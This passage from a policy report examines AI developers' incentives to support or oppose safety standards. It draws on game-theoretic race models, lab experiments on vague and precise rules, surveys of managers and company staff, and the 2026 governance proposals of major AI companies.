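A developer's view of a standard should also depend on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. With these payoffs, if the chance of disaster is below about 13%, both companies earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so both would oppose the standard. Above 51.5%, two safe companies have no reason to become unsafe even without a penalty, although two unsafe ones may stay unsafe until the risk reaches 92.1%. Developers with identical finances could therefore disagree about a standard only because they disagree about the risk. The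 payoffs also exclude harm to everyone else, so the public may want a standard at a level of risk where neither company does.

### Commitments that companies may refuse

When the risk is low, a rule that punishes every unsafe choice makes both companies poorer. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for an arrangement that would prevent reckless racing without this cost. In their model, unsafe development is again 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is so large that earnings along the way hardly matter. A disaster wipes out the benefits of the company that took the risk. The outcome depends on how likely that is:

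- Below 33%, companies choose unsafe development, and their combined payoff is higher that way. They reach the prize 1.5 times as fast, which is worth it as long as they have more than a two-thirds chance of avoiding disaster.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would do better together by being safe, but competition pushes them into unsafe development.
- Above 78%, they choose safe development without any help.

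Only the middle range needs a regulator. But a regulator may not know which range applies, because the risks of a new technology are hard to estimate until many people use it, and by then the technology may be hard to control.

Han and colleagues therefore let companies choose whether to commit to safety. Before a race, two companies can agree to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A company that breaks the agreement loses speed as a punishment, but a company that refused it is not punished.

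In this model, 100 companies meet in pairs, and each tends to copy strategies that have earned others more instead of planning ahead. A company can refuse an agreement and be either safe or unsafe. It can also agree and cheat, agree and comply, or agree, comply and punish cheats at some loss to itself. Companies that comply with agreements are unsafe when the other company refuses to make one.

When risk is low, companies that refuse safety agreements and cut corners take over. In the lower part of the middle range, companies that punish cheating take over. Others gain nothing by refusing an agreement with them, because the punishers then race too, and gain little by breaking one, because the punishers slow them down. At higher risks, companies that are safe without any agreement dominate. Some cheats survive if punishment hurts the punisher as much as the cheat. The results are similar when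 an outside institution does the punishing, though a weaker penalty works less well in the middle range.

The word "voluntary" in the paper's title refers only to joining. A company that joins faces a penalty for cheating, but it owes nothing to a rival that stays out. The Seoul commitments contain no such penalty, so the model is a better argument for enforceable contracts between developers than for public pledges.

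The paper's idea of over-regulation also calls for caution, because it assumes that a disaster harms only the company that took the risk. "Over-regulation" therefore means regulation that leaves developers worse off. By this measure, a regulator should leave companies alone even if they run a 30% chance of disaster. That might be reasonable for a product whose failure would ruin only its maker, but hardly for one that could injure thousands of other people.

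### Watching rivals and responding to them

Two models from 2026 assume instead that one developer's disaster harms its rivals as well. They reach different conclusions about whether developers can restrain themselves.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and danger arises when the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can last. Under restraint, each company holds back as long as the other does, and a breach by either starts a permanent race. That threat can sustain restraint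 without a government.

Mutual restraint works only if a company can see what its rival is doing. If developers hide new models until they deploy them, one that cheats can build a lead before its rivals react. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives only if that delay is short enough. A developer that wants mutual restraint therefore has a reason to support disclosure rules, even rules that do not limit what anyone may build.

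*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is more pessimistic. In its model, three companies each choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable, from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going faster improves a company's chance of winning the market, and each company considers only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. When the companies race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would maximise the companies' joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

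A voluntary pledge to stay at the slower pace would collapse, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Gan also finds that the type of standard matters. Requiring every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk only to 54%, because the companies move more of their remaining computing power into the race in response.

The two papers differ partly because the companies in Gan's model pick one pace and keep it, so they cannot punish a rival that cheats. Real developers can change course, but they may not find out about a rival's progress in time to respond. Gan's figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition to reproduce the assumed speed. The common rule would nearly halt capability research,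 cutting it from 50% of computing power to 0.06%. The companies in the model accept this partly because their payoffs exclude revenue earned in the meantime. Real companies need revenue to pay their bills and satisfy investors, so they would probably object to a much milder limit.

### Rules for model makers and for their customers

Developers also have to share the work of safety with the businesses that build products on their models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) calls the maker of the general-purpose model the generalist and the business that adapts it the specialist. In the paper's simplest example, the two first agree how to split the revenue. The generalist then brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist may raise it further. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the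 amount of safety it added. If either walks away, neither earns anything.

| Legal minimum | Safety when the generalist finishes | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, the generalist and the specialist split the revenue equally and each adds 0.25. A law then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. Although this is slightly below what the companies were already achieving, it gives the generalist a new option.

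Suppose the equal split stayed in place and the generalist did no safety work. The specialist would have to supply all 0.49 or leave the market. It would earn 0.245 and spend 0.240, so it would stay. The generalist would earn 0.245, compared with 0.19 before. In the paper's example, the companies can also change the split, and they choose the one that gives the largest combined payoff when the specialist only just complies. The generalist then gets 88% of the revenue, and the specialist just breaks even.

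Safety falls by only 0.01 in this example, and the transfer of money is much larger. Still, Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form where the two companies share revenue, some low minimum for the specialist reduces safety. "Weak" here means undemanding, not vaguely worded.

Requiring more of both companies doubles safety and raises both payoffs. A voluntary agreement would not work, because once the generalist had done its part, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest that some companies may openly call for regulation because the law makes that promise credible.

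Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring. In this model, one developer sells access to several competing businesses, which bear the cost of accidents such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. A minimum safety standard below the level that businesses already reach changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces the developer's safety spending. One difference among several between the two models is that Tsoy's developer invests in safety before negotiating its fee, so it can charge more for a safer AI model. Whether a weak rule backfires may therefore depend on the contracts between developers and their customers.

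The developer in Tsoy's model may still invest less than is best for the industry as a whole, because its fees capture only part of the benefit. Very strict rules reduce profits and could drive the developer out of the market. The model excludes catastrophic risks, so it is more relevant to everyday errors than to the dangers that frontier safety frameworks address.

### Standards that hurt rivals more

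A company may also want a standard because complying is expensive for its rivals. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out competitors. Predatory pricing costs the large company money at once for an uncertain reward later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals stay in business, because they produce less and the price goes up. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

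The strategy pays if the price the dominant company can charge rises by more than its average cost. Suppose a standard adds $1 to the dominant company's cost per customer and $4 to that of its smaller rivals, and the market price rises by $2 as the rivals supply less. The dominant company then earns $1 more from each customer it keeps. If customers can easily switch to something the standard does not cover, such as a free model from abroad, the price may hardly rise, and the dominant company then loses money too.

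A fixed cost doesn't make an additional customer more expensive to serve, but it may drive a smaller company out of the market or keep a new one from entering. An audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.2% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20% from one with $100 million.

Few companies would openly ask a legislature for help against their competitors. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, explains how they can get that help without asking openly. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the laws shut down their competition. The Baptists supplied a public reason for the laws, and both groups gained.

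Yandle developed the idea after reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, when he found that some businesses feared losing the costly rules he had expected them to oppose. Regulators also had reason to prefer simple, uniform requirements, which are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. Companies can turn against a rule that once protected them, for example when new technology makes the protected way of doing business obsolete. AI methods change fast, so a developer that helps write a standard around its current practices may want it removed a few years later.

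Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in the essay *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. The theory explains how a coalition can form but does not show that a particular company is a bootlegger. A developer's managers may sincerely fear an accident and also notice that a rule would hurt their competitors. Selfish support also does not make a rule bad, since Sunday closing laws could have reduced drinking whatever the bootleggers wanted.

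### Which developers should support which standards

Each reason for wanting a standard predicts a different pattern of support, and some positions would be hard to square with it:

| Reason for support | Who should be keenest | What they should ask for | What would count against this explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping rivals from undercutting | Careful developers that are losing business to less careful ones | Enforced duties that bind all serious competitors | Opposing inspections or penalties |
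| Reassuring customers | Little-known developers, and those selling to cautious buyers such as hospitals | Certificates from independent bodies | Insisting on self-assessment |
| Replacing many rules with one | Developers that operate in many states or countries | A single text that overrides local ones | Rejecting a single text as strict as the local ones |
| A defence in court | Wealthy developers that expect lawsuits | A precise list of practices with a safe harbour | Giving up the legal protection without a fight |
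| Burdening competitors | Developers that can comply more cheaply than their rivals | High fixed costs, or rules modelled on their own practices | Supporting exemptions for smaller rivals |

The leader in a race may like regulation more or less than its followers do, depending on whom the regulation covers. In the restrained outcome that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader waits while the follower keeps developing at full speed until it catches up. A limit that applies only to the most capable models would therefore take away the leader's advantage, and followers should welcome it. The leader should prefer duties that apply to everyone, such as tests before any release, especially if it already runs them. A follower might resist these duties because shortcuts are its best chance of catching up, which fits the race experiment whose title says that falling behind drives unsafe development.

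Whether a standard favors closed or open-weight developers depends mostly on the type of duty it imposes. A closed developer runs its model on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. An open-weight developer lets anyone download a copy, which it cannot monitor or recall. Closed developers will therefore probably find continuing duties to monitor users fairly cheap, while open-weight developers will probably prefer a single test before release or rules for whoever deploys the model. If Laufer and colleagues are right, any maker of general-purpose models, open or closed, may gain from undemanding rules that apply only to deployers.

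*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models an established developer that sometimes limits openness to keep a newcomer out, which would give it a reason to oppose a law requiring openness. In Gan's more extreme case, all companies publish their capability findings at once, so none can get ahead and they slow to the coordinated pace without a speed limit. Real publication is late and incomplete, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of releasing a finished model's weights.

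Large developers are likely to tolerate the fixed costs of a standard better than small ones, so small ones are likely to ask for exemptions based on size. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) notes that compliance costs can reinforce market concentration. But a small developer may gain more from a trusted certificate, because it has no reputation to offer buyers.

The models behind these predictions treat a company as a single decision-maker pursuing profit, but a real developer has founders, staff and investors who may disagree about both the risks and the law. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), most existing models also assume an arms race or a winner-takes-all contest, and AI development need not work that way. If several companies can share the market profitably, each has less to gain from cutting corners and less need for a standard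 to stop its rivals from doing so.

Even if the models accurately predicted a developer's position, its motive would not always be clear. A large, closed developer with a technical lead could support mandatory testing for any of the five reasons, or because its managers think testing will prevent a disaster. Its motive is easier to infer from its positions on who must comply, who checks, what happens to violators and whether small companies are exempt.

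## Experiments on how people and firms respond to vague and detailed rules

Most controlled evidence on vague and precise rules comes from outside AI. The participants were mainly online workers, members of the public, finance executives and business managers. Experimenters can change a rule's wording without changing its burden, so they can test the theory's prediction that people become cautious when a rule is slightly vague and careless when it is very vague.

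### Mild and great vagueness in the laboratory

Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, tested this most directly. Participants in a laboratory chose how much of an activity to undertake, with a threshold standing in for the legal limit. The experimenters varied how widely the threshold could move. Participants over-complied when it could move only a little, undertaking less of the activity than was efficient, and undertook too much when it could move a lot. In the worked example, the developer likewise spends more on safety as the range of possible requirements widens, then stops spending altogether.

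Two other results suggest that vagueness is worse than theory predicts. Compliant choices became steadily rarer as the threshold became more variable. Individual behaviour was also erratic even at the lowest level of variability, so the threshold no longer coordinated what people did. In Calfee and Craswell's model, by contrast, companies with the same costs and benefits all respond to a vague duty in the same way. If real developers varied as these participants did, a good average level of care would do little to reassure a regulator, because one careless developer can cause an accident however much the others spend on safety. Developers would also find it harder to trust one another to comply, and the effectiveness of a moderate penalty in the two-company race depends on that trust.

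The experiment shows that the prediction can hold for real people. It can't be used to work out how vague an AI law would have to be before it led to neglect instead of caution, because no one has measured how vague a duty of "reasonable care" is.

### Vagueness as an excuse

People may also treat an unclear rule as an excuse to break it. In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) ran experiments with 3,226 American online workers, whose choices affected their pay. Ambiguity substantially reduced compliance. Seeing someone else bend or break the rule also reduced it, but seeing someone comply did not increase it. An ambiguous rule and a bad example together reduced compliance no more than either did alone. Molleman and colleagues infer that many people follow a rule until they get an opportunity to break it to their own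 advantage. Weaker social norms seem to be the cause, since in further experiments people disapproved less of bending a rule when it was ambiguous.

The economic theory doesn't include this mechanism. The railway in Calfee and Craswell's example takes more risk because a court might let it off, whereas these participants may also have felt that bending an unclear rule was less wrong. Something similar could happen inside an AI company. An employee can easily object when a colleague skips a test that the law names, but will find it harder to object if the law requires only "adequate" testing and the colleague says the testing was adequate.

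*Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) compared specific rules with general principles. The choice between them affected compliance only when participants had information about social norms, and a norm of non-compliance had a much greater effect than a norm of compliance. A second study found that ambiguity interacted with self-interest in a similar way. Vague wording may therefore do little harm by itself but more in an industry where companies stand to gain from cutting corners and believe that others already do.

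Both studies found that bad examples influence people more than good ones. This complicates the argument for disclosure in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies find it easier to hold back when they can observe each other, because disclosure would also show every developer which rivals had done the minimum.

Legal uncertainty can make people less calculating. Feldman and Lifshitz (2011), in *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty*, asked a representative panel of Israelis how they would hire workers. An employer can avoid providing some benefits by treating a worker as an independent contractor, and the researchers varied how certain this legal advantage was. When the advantage was uncertain, it had less influence on what respondents said they would do, but it still affected how they thought other people would behave. Respondents may have understood their own motives better than other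 people's, or they may have flattered themselves. The same doubt applies to any survey that asks developers how they would respond to a law.

### When detail helps and when people exploit it

Detailed rules can help people who do not know what to do. In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017) asked participants to edit a document using one of eight versions of the instructions. These were either vague or detailed, with or without an appeal to good faith, and with or without monitoring. The researchers measured compliance and performance separately, since an editor can follow every instruction and still produce a poor document. Participants performed better with detailed instructions than with vague ones, which the researchers connect to the need for guidance in a task like editing. They had expected detail combined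 with monitoring to increase compliance but harm performance and trust.

AI developers would benefit in the same way only if whoever wrote the rule knew more than the developers about making a model safe. Based on Schuett and colleagues' assessment, this is more plausible for incident reports than for tests of a new model.

Experts can also use their knowledge to get around a detailed rule. In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) ran two experiments with chief financial officers to find out when these executives would report aggressively, meaning choose an accounting treatment more flattering than the underlying transaction justified. The executives were less likely to do so under the less precise standard.

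A later paper, *Standard precision and aggressive financial reporting*, connects this result with earlier research in which managers designed transactions around precise rules to suit their own incentives. Suppose a rule treats a lease as debt if it covers at least 75% of an asset's useful life. A company can sign a lease for 74% to keep the debt out of its accounts. Similarly, an AI developer could train a model just below a legal limit on computing power.

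The executives also agreed with one another more under the less precise standard. This is surprising because people usually defend precise rules by saying that everyone will read them the same way. Diver treats agreement among a rule's audience as a sign of transparency, and by that measure the less precise standard was more transparent. This is probably because finance executives share training and professional conventions that fill the gaps in a general text. Frontier developers have fewer settled conventions about testing, so they might disagree far more about what "adequate" means.

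Executives applying the more precise standard were less likely to report aggressively if their company had a strong audit committee, the board members who supervise financial reporting. The comparable safeguard in AI would be a board or outside evaluator able to question whether a test result reflects what the model can do.

### A survey of managers about AI regulation

In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment on AI regulation itself, though they studied managers whose companies might use AI rather than frontier developers. They surveyed US managers online in August 2019 and collected 2,610 responses. They kept 1,245 after removing non-managers, people at businesses with fewer than 50 employees, and respondents who were inattentive or implausibly quick. The managers worked in healthcare, retail and wholesale, or transport.

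All the managers read a short text about the spread of AI. The control group's text also mentioned safety, bias, privacy and transparency, but not regulation. The other managers each read about one of four kinds of law. They all then said how many business processes, from none to ten or more, they would adopt AI for in the following year. They also divided an AI budget among six uses, including developing an AI strategy.

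| What the managers read about | Planned adoption, compared with the control group | Share of AI budget for strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed federal law requiring firms to disclose how they build AI systems and report the effects | 0.55 fewer processes, or about 16% of the average | Up 3 percentage points |
| The regulator for their own industry | A smaller fall, not statistically significant | Up 2.2 points |
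| Existing law, including liability for negligence and discrimination | A larger fall than for the Act, but the two are statistically indistinguishable | Up 2.7 points |
| California's consumer privacy law | A fall that is significant only after adjusting for differences between managers and firms | No change |

The average manager gave about 15% of the budget to strategy, so an extra 3 points is a noticeable increase. The money was taken mostly from training existing staff and buying AI products, and the total budget did not change significantly. All four texts made managers attach more importance to safety, but none significantly changed their overall plans for joint research, patents or new AI products.

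Lee and colleagues conclude that industry-specific regulation deters adoption less than general regulation does. It would be easy to mistake this for a result about precision. However, "general" here meant that the law applied to every industry, and the description of the Act was fairly detailed. The industry texts also differed greatly in how restrictive they sounded:

- Healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration planned to approve AI products before sale and approve later changes to their algorithms.
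- Transport managers read that the road safety regulator wanted to remove unnecessary barriers and was issuing voluntary guidance.
- Retail managers read that the Federal Trade Commission had held hearings and would probably require companies to assess and disclose the effects of their AI systems.

In retail, all four texts reduced planned adoption by similar amounts, between 23% and 28%, so the industry-specific text had no clear advantage. In transport, none of the texts had a significant effect. The overall result may therefore be due as much to the industries and the strictness of the texts as to how specific the regulation was.

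The text about existing law is better evidence on vagueness because it described no new burden. The same laws already applied to everyone in the survey, including the control group. Yet reminding managers of these laws reduced planned adoption at least as much as describing a new Act did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about how existing laws apply to AI. But managers may not have been thinking about lawsuits until they read the text, in which case a reminder of a clear liability could have had the same effect. To tell these explanations apart, the survey would have needed another text that described the same liability precisely.

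The researchers also suggest that clearer rules could increase adoption, since general AI regulation and existing law seem to deter managers about equally. For that to happen, the new rules would have to replace existing liability or clarify it. If a statute left negligence law unchanged, managers would have to worry about both.

The managers spent an average of 7.3 minutes on the survey and made no real investments. In a summary for the Brookings Institution, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers stress that they measured intentions rather than behaviour. The survey also compared four texts on more than twenty outcomes. Even if the texts had no effect, about four of those comparisons would probably be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The fall in adoption under the general Act is more convincing than most of the smaller results because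 it hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

### How far the results fit the prediction

The experiment by Hoeppner and Lyhs supports the prediction best because it increased vagueness by degrees. An experiment that compares one precise wording with one vague wording cannot detect a U-shape, because either more care or less would fit the theory. The results for the cautious finance executives and the rule-breaking online workers therefore both fit the theory, but neither is strong evidence for it.

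The size of the penalty could also explain the difference. In the worked example, the developer facing the widest range of requirements spends nothing on safety. If its expected liability were $50 million instead of $30 million, each $1 million spent on safety would reduce that liability by $1.25 million, and the developer would spend the full $40 million. A finance executive who misreads an accounting standard probably has more to lose than an online worker who bends a rule. The same vague duty could lead AI developers to neglect safety where lawsuits are unlikely and to be too cautious where a court could award very large damages.

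The managers' survey fits the theory less well, because AI adoption is an imperfect measure of care. A company that uses AI in fewer processes takes less risk, but it does not necessarily test its remaining systems better. For a developer, the nearest equivalent to reducing adoption would be to cancel or delay a product. A law could cause many delays without improving the safety of the models that developers release.

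### From individuals to AI companies

A company with lawyers will probably respond differently from an individual in an experiment. Good legal advice narrows what a vague duty might mean, so a large developer might keep trying to comply where a less well-advised company would give up. But lawyers and engineers can also find gaps in a precise rule. The results for finance executives are therefore likely to be a better guide to frontier developers than those for document editors, and a company that earns billions from a release may have a stronger incentive to exploit detailed rules.

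In the managers' survey, businesses with less than $10 million in annual revenue accounted for most of the fall in planned adoption. Managers of larger businesses responded mainly to the reminder of existing law, after which they paid more attention to privacy and data security and planned to hire more managers. Frontier developers are far larger, so the 16% figure probably overstates how much a new disclosure law would discourage them. Their fear of lawsuits, though, could be more like the managers' fear.

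How companies respond to a rule seems to depend on more than its wording. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) studied companies in China that were certified to ISO standards. Companies certified to the same standards complied to different degrees, depending on their customers' preferences, how closely customers monitored them, the sanctions they expected and their own capabilities. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between the companies may have mattered. Still, it suggests that an AI developer could hold a certificate without following the standard in practice if no customer checked.

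The largest difference between the experiments and AI policy is that participants could not change the rule. They could only follow it, bend it or do less of the activity. A developer can also lobby for a different rule, send engineers to the committee that drafts it, or challenge it in court. A weakness in the text could therefore affect which rule the company supports as well as how it later complies. The company might favour a precise rule because it sees a way around it, or a vague one because it expects to influence the guidance. The experiments cannot show how often this happens, because participants did not choose between rules.

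*Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025), a more recent survey, asked decision-makers in Danish firms which policies they wanted. Some of them received information about the economic effects of AI or about its regulation. Firms that saw risks in AI were more likely to support regulating it, as the race models would predict. But the researchers did not assign firms their views of the risk, so something else could explain both those views and the support for regulation. These firms are also users of AI and would not bear the duties that frontier developers object to.

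Researchers could study the dispute over AI safety standards more directly by giving developers' compliance staff different drafts of the same duty. Some would read a vague draft and others a precise one with the same expected cost. All would then say what testing they would recommend and whether their company should support the draft. Researchers would have to assign the drafts to individual employees because there are too few frontier developers to compare whole companies. Staff who expected legislators to read the results might also exaggerate the harm from whichever draft their employer opposed.

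## What developers say they want: surveys, interviews and policy statements

The experiments do not show what AI developers would ask for given the choice. Some of their staff have answered surveys, and the companies have filed comments with agencies and published proposals for laws. These sources are a good guide to what a company will endorse in public but a poorer guide to its reasons.

### What company staff supported in 2023

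In the 2023 expert survey *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 25 of the 51 respondents worked at AI companies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks.) Between 26 April and 8 May, respondents anonymously rated up to 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

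Company staff were the most enthusiastic group. They gave an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 from people at think tanks and nonprofits and 1.16 from academics, and both gaps were statistically significant. The survey therefore gives no support to the idea that people inside these companies dislike safety practices in general. Their enthusiasm did vary by practice:

| A leading AI company should... | Company staff | Academics | Think tanks and nonprofits |
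|---|---|---|---|
| accept scrutiny from other AI companies | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| notify a government body before deploying a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Company staff were more comfortable than other respondents with scrutiny from fellow specialists, but less supportive of notifying a government before a release and of pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9 for pausing). None of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant, and two of the groups had only 13 members, so these results are at most weak evidence.

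The most disputed statement was that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any existing one; 16.2% of respondents disagreed with it. Although this statement is among the more restrictive on the list, company staff supported it slightly more than other respondents did.

Two of the statements named frameworks as examples, and both drew many "I don't know" answers. A quarter of respondents gave that answer to the statement on enterprise risk management, which cited NIST's framework and a general ISO standard. The researchers suspect that many people were unfamiliar with the examples. In Diver's terms, naming a document can make a requirement more specific but less accessible.

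The researchers chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so the respondents probably included more safety specialists than lawyers or sales executives. A safety specialist may favour a practice that the chief executive opposes. The statements were also about what companies should do, not what the law should force them to do. The researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons, so a person who disagreed with a statement may have found it too vague, too restrictive or wrong.

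### What companies told NIST in 2024

Official filings reflect a company's own position more closely. In early 2024, NIST received 202 comments on the generative AI guidance that President Biden had ordered it to write as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework.

According to a summary by the news site Axios, the technology companies broadly wanted guidance that fit with other countries' rules, was not too strict or prescriptive, and drew on what they were already doing. Google asked for a general roadmap. Meta and Amazon wanted NIST to build on existing standards and fill the gaps. OpenAI pointed to its own testing and urged the government to work with outside experts. Salesforce asked NIST not to rely on watermarks as the main way to detect AI-generated content.

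Anthropic asked NIST to spend its limited resources on a robust, standardised benchmark that companies could use alongside their internal tests. It wanted more precision, at least in measurement, while most of the others wanted latitude. It was not necessarily asking for a stricter standard, since a benchmark without a pass mark does not prohibit anything.

Companies may have wanted NIST to use existing company practices simply because no one had tried any others. That choice would also have made compliance cheapest for the companies whose practices NIST adopted. NIST was writing voluntary guidance, so the comments are weak evidence of how the same companies would have responded to a binding version.

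### What the companies proposed in 2026

By 2026 the companies were discussing mandatory national rules. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) all came out in June. In August Meta published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of Microsoft's position mainly on a blueprint from 2023, so the company's position may have changed since.

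| Company | What it wants precise | What it wants flexible | Could the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Who must comply, what they must publish and when, and the grounds on which an agency may act | How to test for each risk and which safeguards are enough | Yes, as one option, on listed grounds and perhaps only through a court |
| OpenAI | The deadline for government tests, when an updated model needs new ones, and common standards for audits | Safeguards, which should suit the way the developer deploys the model | No. It could test and recommend |
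| Google | What a company's safety framework must contain and which documents auditors see, followed later by technical benchmarks | Risk thresholds and safeguards, which each company sets until national standards exist | Unclear. Companies would attest that they had followed their own framework |
| Microsoft (2023) | Licence requirements and advance notice of large training runs | The balance between security and openness, which it treats as unresolved | Yes, by refusing a licence |
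| Meta | Very little | The timing of any government review, and release criteria, which a company's own board approves | No |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are more precise about procedures than about how safe a model must be. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train its models and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report every six months. The most important test is whether its models pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", but Anthropic puts no number on "significant". OpenAI would have companies explain why the remaining risks are "appropriately managed", which is equally open to interpretation.

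This combination of specific reporting duties and fairly abstract safety frameworks is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended. It may reflect the lack of a settled way to measure catastrophic risk. It also suits developers, because a report costs much less than a cancelled product. The limits of the science and the interests of developers explain the texts equally well.

Much of the precision developers ask for would bind the government or its auditors instead of the companies. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release, once it has the staff and equipment. Congress would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Google wants auditors to receive a predefined set of documents and to let the company respond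 to their findings before they finalise a report. Under one of Anthropic's options, an agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

These limits would make the law more predictable for developers, but they could also make it more lenient. Suppose Congress gives CAISI 30 days for an evaluation that takes 60 with its current staff. The deadline would be precise, but every model would reach the public before CAISI had finished. With twice the staff, CAISI might be able to run a demanding test in the same 30 days. How restrictive OpenAI's proposal would be therefore depends partly on CAISI's budget, which Congress would set separately.

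Meta complains of rigidity rather than vagueness. Zuckerberg objects to "a rigid process and review timeline that is followed in all cases", because he argues that delaying releases by even a month could sometimes cost the United States its lead. He proposes that frontier developers instead share partly trained versions of new models with the government and lend it engineers to fix security weaknesses. He accepts that more time for safety work may be worthwhile when the American lead is longer. He is asking for case-by-case judgment, which Google and OpenAI mostly try to limit.

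### Who could stop a release

Anthropic goes furthest among the three June proposals. It describes an agency that could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

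The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options, along with possible limits on them, such as requiring the agency to go to court first. It adds that policymakers could start with something lighter.

If the agency could not rely on its own view of the risk, its power would depend heavily on the outside evaluators. An evaluator that wanted repeat business might avoid finding a significant risk. Anthropic calls this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially when the stakes are high. The evaluators would also publish their reviews and could openly disagree with the developer. Google, by contrast, would send final audit reports confidentially to the new regulatory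 body it proposes, so rivals and the public would learn less from them.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the government's CAISI would not "approve or block deployments", though developers would have to publish its findings and explain how they had responded. Pielemeier and colleagues say OpenAI does not address the question of a government veto, but their sources are two other OpenAI texts.

OpenAI's tone had changed by September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane wanted governments to set those limits but did not say whether CAISI should now be able to enforce them.

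Google proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. The proposal is modelled partly on FINRA, the body that regulates US stockbrokers. Before releasing a substantially new model, a developer would attest to the organisation that it had followed its own safety framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Google does not say what would happen to the model if the organisation rejected the attestation. The company has also described the audits in different ways. Its white paper discusses a "regime" with requirements, whereas Walker (2026), its president of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

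In the autumn, Anthropic's policy proposals shifted from regulating releases towards regulating the speed of development. In September, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His second essay, in November, proposed principles for legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include placing evaluators inside the companies with access like that of employees, and setting a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems without people.

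Zuckerberg rejected the September call within days. He argued that companies already face "significant liability" for harm and that each has the responsibility and the incentive to train its own models safely, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). In the two-company race, that incentive is strong enough only when a disaster is likely, and liability strengthens it only up to the amount the company can pay.

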